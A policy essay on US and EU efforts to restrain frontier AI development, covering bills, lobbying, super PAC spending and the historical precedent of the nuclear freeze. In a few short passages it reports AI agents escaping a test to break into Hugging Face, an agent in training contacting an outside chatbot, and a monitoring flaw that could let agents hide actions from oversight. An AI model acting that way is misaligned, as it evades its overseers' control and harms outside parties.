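Even a signed law would leave much of the outcome to the executive branch. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause AI development until the department has its staff and its rules. Officials can usually weaken a law they dislike by not writing the rules that put it into effect, but under this bill that would prolong the pause. A hostile president would do better to staff the department quickly with people he trusted and have them write lenient rules. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but his appointees would decide what counted as superintelligence and whether to prosecute anyone.

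Companies could then sue on constitutional grounds, such as property and speech, or argue that the department had misread the law. The second argument has been easier to win since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A vaguer definition of superintelligence would give a court more room to substitute its own.

A treaty would add another veto point, since ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but a later president can usually abandon them just as easily.

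### What the new House majority can and cannot do

The bill lapses with the outgoing Congress on 3 January 2027, as all unfinished bills do, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It had no number when they unveiled it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. McQue reports that Sanders plans several AI bills next year and still wants the ban.

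The new majority can hold hearings, demand documents and make executives testify under oath. Casar has already asked for that, and in October Lofgren and other Democrats asked five companies to explain their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted in unintended ways. Inquiries don't restrict anyone, but they could produce evidence that changes votes, particularly if they uncover an incident the companies had kept quiet.

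Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a large bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence authorisation bill. Trump would have to accept the provisions or veto the whole bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats might try this, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. But this method suits short provisions, such as a few pages on testing or liability. A ban that creates a cabinet department would be very conspicuous in a defence bill, and the 60-vote requirement would still apply.

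Most leading Democrats put other goals first. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, prioritises protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Lori Trahan, one of the party's main voices on AI in the House, wants independent experts to evaluate leading models and wants companies to be liable for harm. According to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, the party's plan for its first hundred days focuses on the cost of living and on investigating the administration.

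### The dispute over state laws

A state could restrict AI without Congress. California's restrictions alone could have a large effect, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, would block such restrictions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

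Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them through Congress. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which under Senate rules needed only a simple majority to pass. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In September a House Republican proposed a temporary ban instead, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

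The president then acted on his own. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld certain federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to keep. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

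In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year, although a trade group had asked him to veto it.

Congress meanwhile looked for a compromise. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the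 federal requirements a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. At a panel discussion on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised the three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The Senate's 99–1 vote against pre-empting state AI laws is weak evidence that it would support restraint. Senators who care about children's safety, states' rights, copyright or extinction could all oppose pre-emption without agreeing on anything else. Leicht argues that the coalition held together because its members only had to stop something. Supporters of a restraint bill, however, would have to agree on what to do. The veto points that make such a bill hard to pass also make it hard to pre-empt state laws, since 41 senators can block either.

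### What does pass

Illinois, New York and California have passed laws that require the largest developers to report on safety or submit to audits. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September to speed up the state's independent oversight law. These laws let companies train any model, provided they document it. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. But it applies only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty would prohibit training.

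Cities and states have been more willing to restrict data centres. Voters in 43 cities did so in November, according to NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, and Texas has paused grid approvals for them. Such measures could slow AI development if enough places adopted them, because new models need more compute and compute needs electricity. At present they mostly affect where companies build and what it costs them, and moving a data centre does not make the models trained there less capable.

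The bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March would close this gap by stopping construction nationwide. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers new data centres and upgrades to existing ones, and would ban exports of AI hardware to data centres in countries without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) cites the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have said they would favour slowing down if others did too.

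The bill's moratorium would let companies keep training models in the data centres they already have. Before lifting it, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products, which the bill connects to the future of humanity, among other things. Congress would also have to prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, protect electricity bills and the climate, give communities a say, end subsidies and guarantee union jobs. Someone who cares only about extinction would find most of these conditions irrelevant, and a trade unionist might think the same of federal approval.

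It is hard to see the data-centre measures as votes for restraint, because the voters who passed them were mostly worried about resources and the environment. A company can meet those worries by paying for its own power, and Congress is already moving in that direction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that changes federal permitting and directs regulators to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. If the final law works, it could remove the grievance that brought many people into the coalition.

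The case for treating these measures as steps is that they create people and institutions that could do more later. Two state legislators who wrote AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, will enter the House in January. Auditors who have spent years inside AI companies will know what to look for, and a government that already receives incident reports will learn of a serious failure sooner. This argument seems stronger for the audit laws than for the building restrictions, since a restraint regime would need inspectors anyway. Leicht would welcome audits too, as part of a plan that makes a pause unnecessary, so a legislator can vote for them without having decided whether she wants a pause.

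### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is the closest American precedent for a popular attempt to halt a dangerous technology. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. Within two years polls commonly found support above 70 per cent, and perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. But most respondents turned against a freeze when pollsters asked them to suppose it would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

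Wisconsin voters approved a nuclear weapons freeze in September 1982, and in November so did voters in eight of the nine other states that held referendums, with only Arizona rejecting it. But the referendums were not binding, because states have no authority over nuclear weapons. The AI debate has not yet had a comparable vote, since the November 2026 measures concerned buildings.

Congress was slower to back the nuclear freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. Democrats gained 26 seats in the midterms, and in May 1983 the House passed a resolution by 278 to 149, but only after opponents had amended it so that the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. Later that month the House also voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. Evidently some members saw the resolution as a way to satisfy their voters without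 stopping a weapon. The Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40 in October. President Reagan opposed it throughout, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it.

The freeze did not become law, despite support in polls, referendums and a large House majority. Historians disagree about its other effects. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, gives the American and European peace movements much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards negotiation, and so for the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent*, describes how politicians adopted the movement's language and diluted its demand. These accounts can all be partly true. Public pressure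 may well have made Reagan want to be seen negotiating, but the treaty still required a Soviet leader willing to make concessions.

In one respect, AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Governments build nuclear weapons with public money, so Congress can stop a missile by refusing to fund it, and in 1985 it limited the MX to 50 missiles in existing silos. AI companies train their models mainly with private money, so training continues if Congress does nothing.

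## How AI companies can block or weaken restraint

A company that opposes restraint needs to win at only one veto point to block a law, and if the law passes anyway, the company can still try to weaken it. AI companies can afford to fight at every stage. Their spending is much easier to track than its effects.

### Why a few companies organise more easily than the public

The standard explanation of why small groups so often beat large ones in politics comes from the economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law helps or harms everyone in a group, whether or not they fought for it, so each member is tempted to let the others pay for the fight. Suppose a campaign costs C and would be worth V to the whole group, and one member would receive a fraction F of that. This member gains by paying for the entire campaign alone if

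F × V > C.

In a group of a few large companies, somebody's share may well be big enough. In a group of millions, nobody's is.

Some partly invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a $100 million campaign would lower the chance of a halt by one percentage point. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). If a halt would cut one company's value by a tenth, lowering the chance by one point is worth about $1 billion to that company's shareholders, about ten times the cost of the campaign. Suppose also that 250 million adults would each gain $1,000 from a halt. One percentage point is worth $2.5 billion to them together but only $10 to each, so none would pay for a rival campaign.

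The argument applies even to people who care a great deal, because a donation from someone who expects AI to kill her still barely changes the outcome.

Olson's logic applies to companies too, since each could leave the cost to its competitors. In AI, a few very rich donors have solved this problem for the industry, and one company, Anthropic, has done much the same for the other side. Large groups do sometimes win. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to the American car-safety and clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s, which Congress passed over the objections of concentrated industries after skilled campaigners used a scandal to build support.

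### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the total at about $7.5 million, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. But the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the sum should change, so the lower total seems safer.

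Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists in the first quarter at six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. That is more than one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

These sums are weak evidence of opposition to restraint, because disclosures list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. Anthropic's latest list includes child safety, controls on chip exports and a bill to make data centres pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's includes safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when companies share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic, which asks for stricter regulation than most of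 its competitors do, spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $3.8 million. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies lobby for government support as much as against regulation.

### Information and threats to leave

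Lobbyists are often most useful for what they know. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly supply sympathetic legislators with analysis and drafting that a small office can't produce, and seldom change legislators' minds. AI companies are well placed to do this because they can study a model in full before anyone outside has seen it, and they are the first to learn what went wrong in testing. A company could exaggerate what a rule would cost or keep quiet about a failure, and legislators would struggle to notice.

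Companies do not fully control this information. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the incident was hard to hide because it had an outside victim. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infobae. A training compute threshold would also depend less on companies' honesty than a rule about dangerous abilities, because inspectors can count chips.

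Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it singled out models by size instead of by risk. The bill would have covered any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving its headquarters to Texas. A threat to train models abroad is more serious for a country that restrains AI development on its own, but an international regime would largely remove that threat.

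### Paid advocacy and persuasion by AI

Leading the Future, the main political network of AI investors and executives who want light regulation, has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can advertise without naming its donors. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption of state AI laws in late 2025. In May 2026, *Wired* reported that the group was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked Build American AI to several fake accounts. One posed as an AI critic and posted memes that promoted violence against AI. Anyone who believed that account was real would think worse of people who want restraint. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

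AI systems may soon do such work better than people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and measured how far their views moved. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinion about 40 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and the more persuasive models tended to make more false claims.

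In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more impressive than a change in survey answers because donating costs people money.

Participants in these studies had agreed to have the conversation, while a political campaign has to get people's attention first. Supporters of restraint can use the same tools, but an AI company has a special advantage because a very large number of people already ask its chatbot for information, and the company decides how the chatbot answers. There is no good evidence that any company has used this advantage to argue against regulation. Outsiders would probably notice a crude attempt by asking several chatbots the same questions, but a slight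 slant across many ordinary answers would be much harder to detect.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in 2026.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built a very large fund to punish critics and reward friends in both parties.

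Public First formed to counter it and supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Scripps News (2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic gave on condition that the money not go towards elections, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises filings analysed by the news site *The Intercept*. But a donation with that condition can still free a group to spend more of its other money on elections.

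Published totals for both networks vary widely. Leading the Future announced $140 million, a figure that includes commitments and affiliated groups. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. The sum, $75.3 million, matches the figure of just over $75 million in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). One of the three main counts of spending comes from CNBC, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

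| Count | What it covers | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, to 20 October | Filings on federal races | About $34 million | $39 million, including allied groups |
| *The Intercept*, to 26 October | Filings on federal races | $34.8 million | $24.4 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | Broader totals | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

The first two rows agree closely on Leading the Future. They differ on the other side because CNBC included more groups. The parts of CNBC's count add up to $73 million, although UA.News gives the total as $78.5 million. The broader totals probably include state races, the last week of the campaign, and ads that discuss an issue without asking for a vote. The gap is larger for Public First, perhaps in part because much of its money went through a nonprofit.

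Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election. These counts exclude his spending, even though his company xAI develops frontier models.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a bill to make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then supported the final law but continued to oppose Bores, according to a CNBC report that Rep. Lieu's office republished. The network had announced its campaign against him before Hochul signed, so the threat might have influenced her. But the changes also brought the law closer to California's, which is reason enough for a governor to want them.

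The network spent about $8 million against Bores in June's Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Estimates of AI safety groups' spending on his behalf range from $13 million (*The Intercept*) to $19 million (Fortune, 2026), depending on which groups they include. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39 per cent. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, whose allied super PAC spent $10 million.

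Bores's defeat kept an expert critic of the industry out of Congress but gained the industry little in policy. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, WYSU (2026) reports, and after winning he promised to pursue the same agenda. Bores's supporters also outspent the industry, and Bores thought the attacks had drawn attention to AI, so we can't be sure the industry's spending caused his defeat. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators, because Leading the Future had already accepted Bores's law.

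The network also lost a donor over the primary. Brockman had promised a second $25 million, and many OpenAI employees objected. In leaked messages they warned that his donations were hurting the company's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm (2026), an Emirati newspaper. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he withdrew the second gift in September and called the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI. The first $25 million was not recovered. AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, which gives them influence over their employers' politics that customers lack.

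### Why a win rate does not measure influence

At the first count after the election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress had won, as had 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate, 85 per cent against 59, does not by itself show that it was more successful. If, for example, 40 of its candidates had a 98 per cent chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 40 per cent chance, about 42 would have won even if the network had spent nothing.

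By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrats did well across the country that day, so her defeat is weak evidence that the industry's support lost her votes. It does suggest that a few million dollars can't overcome a strong national swing.

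Money probably matters more in primaries for safe seats, because voters can't choose by party and the winner is almost certain to enter Congress. Leading the Future spent most of its money on such primaries, including those described in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Many of its advertisements had nothing to do with AI. ArcaMax (2026) reports that one praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The candidate knew who had paid for the advertisement, even though voters who liked it were not expressing a view on AI.

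To measure influence, researchers would have to look at what legislators do in office. A good study would compare members whom a network backed with similar members it ignored, and check whether they already differed before the money arrived. Very close primaries would be especially useful because the winner and the loser are nearly interchangeable. Researchers could also check whether bills later included wording that companies had proposed. They can't yet do this for the 2026 money because the new Congress hasn't met.

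Older research suggests that money buys access more reliably than votes. In a 2016 field experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the request said the visitors were donors. But a 2003 review of earlier studies, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, found that contributions had no detectable effect on legislators' votes in about three out of four cases.

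The 2026 candidates provide a few early signs of whether campaign spending changes politicians' positions on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Representative Jimmy Panetta, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stresses innovation and competitiveness, but he may have held those views already.

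The most important effect could be that legislators drop bills to avoid becoming the next Bores, which would leave no trace. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, and it plans to spend again in 2028. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters much more than the industry's money. That seems plausible for popular measures such as audits. A permanent ban has less public support, so a legislator who dropped it would have less to fear from voters.

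Supporters of a halt had no large network on their side, because both large networks promote AI. Public First wants transparency and limits on chip exports, and its co-founder Brad Carson would accept a comprehensive federal law that pre-empts state laws. In North Carolina, one of its committees spent more than $1.6 million in a week to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby, according to The Nation (2026). Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group with support from tech workers, is more hostile to the industry, but it too campaigns for safety rules rather than a halt. It had less than $400,000 in July, when Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

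### How Europe delayed its own law

Companies can also weaken a law after it passes. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was to require developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight from August 2026. On 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force. It postponed these duties to December 2027 and gave AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028, a year longer than before.

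Industry had asked for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause. That year Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated that technology companies were spending €151 million a year to lobby EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

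But the EU also had practical reasons. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the bodies writing those standards were far behind schedule. Several governments had not yet appointed regulators, and the Commission missed its own deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. After a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, many European leaders had also come to believe that regulation was holding back growth.

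The missing standards could probably have caused some delay without any lobbying. Lobbying may have affected how long the delay was, and perhaps the choice to move the deadline rather than enforce the rules leniently at first. The two explanations overlap, since companies' own experts sit on the committees that write the standards. Industry didn't get everything it wanted. The delay for most high-risk systems was 16 months instead of two years, and the Omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

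None of this affected the act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are closer to restraint and had applied since August 2025. Supporters of restraint might still conclude that a long gap between passing a rule and applying it gives opponents a second chance to block or weaken it.

### Could the industry come to accept restraint?

The chemical company DuPont is the best-known example of an industry leader that dropped its opposition to a ban. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont opposed most limits on CFCs for the next decade, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. A year later two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production, and in 1988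 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The evidence of damage had become stronger by then, and DuPont feared that the United States would impose rules that its foreign competitors could escape. DuPont could also profit from substitutes, which it said it could develop in about five years if regulation created a market. Few other companies had the skill to do the same. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe stress this commercial motive in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects the popular story that DuPont already had a replacement ready. Either way, DuPont could afford to change its position, because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

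AI companies have two possible substitutes for developing more capable general-purpose models. They could keep selling their existing models, which the draft treaty allows, and the leading company would keep its lead without paying for the next model. They could also build specialised systems, for example for drug discovery. But while a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, an older AI model can't meet demand for a more capable one.

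OpenAI and Anthropic would find the change especially hard because AI is their whole business. Investors value the two companies at nearly $2 trillion combined, while the entire American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025, according to Campaign Legal Center. Even if revenue has passed $100 billion this year, as some estimates suggest, much of that value must depend on the growth investors expect from future models. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they have large advertising businesses, although they have also invested heavily in AI.

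A licensing system is closer to the CFC case than a halt is. A company with a large safety staff could meet strict requirements more cheaply than its competitors, and might profit from those requirements as DuPont hoped to profit from new coolants. That would give it a reason to support audits and approval before release, but not to support a rule that stopped it from training its next model.

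## Why companies that favour a slowdown still compete

The heads of several AI companies say they would accept slower development if their competitors slowed down too. A company that stops alone risks losing customers to a better model and researchers to a laboratory where the most interesting work continues. It also risks losing investors, who paid for growth. Anthropic warned in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

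### When it makes sense to stop

Suppose that two companies each decide whether to stop. These invented scores show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both stop, but a company that stops alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the rival stops, stopping is the better choice when

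4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

so p has to exceed two-thirds. With four rivals the company needs much more confidence, because any one of them could spoil the pause by continuing. If they decide independently, it has to be about 90 per cent sure of each.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and inspectors could solve it by showing every company that the others had stopped. But a company that continues alone might capture the whole market. If that raises its score from 3 to 5, it does better by continuing whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Knowing what the rival is doing no longer helps, so somebody has to punish companies that continue.

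Outsiders can't tell which game the companies are playing, and the answer may differ from company to company. An executive who thinks the race could kill everyone should care less about winning it than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### From the 2023 letter to the employees' appeal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause by all the main developers, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

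*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The objection is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause, even if competitors did not, if the company's safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic would therefore pause only when it was least likely to lose its lead by doing so.

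In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

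### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Each of the two companies stopped some of its work twice in the second half of 2026. Two terms help explain what they stopped. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
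| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Other development, more slowly | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | External tests of hacking ability and riskier reinforcement learning | Less risky training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Tests of its own defences | Less than two weeks |
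| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Small-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

The details of the August pauses come from the companies themselves, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

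OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, but it has ended. It began after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

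Anthropic says no incident caused its November delay in pre-training its next model. It says it wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models. But on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models.

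Outsiders could check very little of this. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pre-training or will see pre-training begin. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because the delay appeared in the prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been assessing Anthropic's safety practices since October and could in principle confirm the dates.

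In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors at least didn't treat six weeks as a serious loss, but they would probably judge a halt of several years very differently.

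### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had become convinced that safety work needed more time, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

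Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety on its own. If one company's refusal is enough to undermine a pause, Zuckerberg's response matters more than the three supportive ones.

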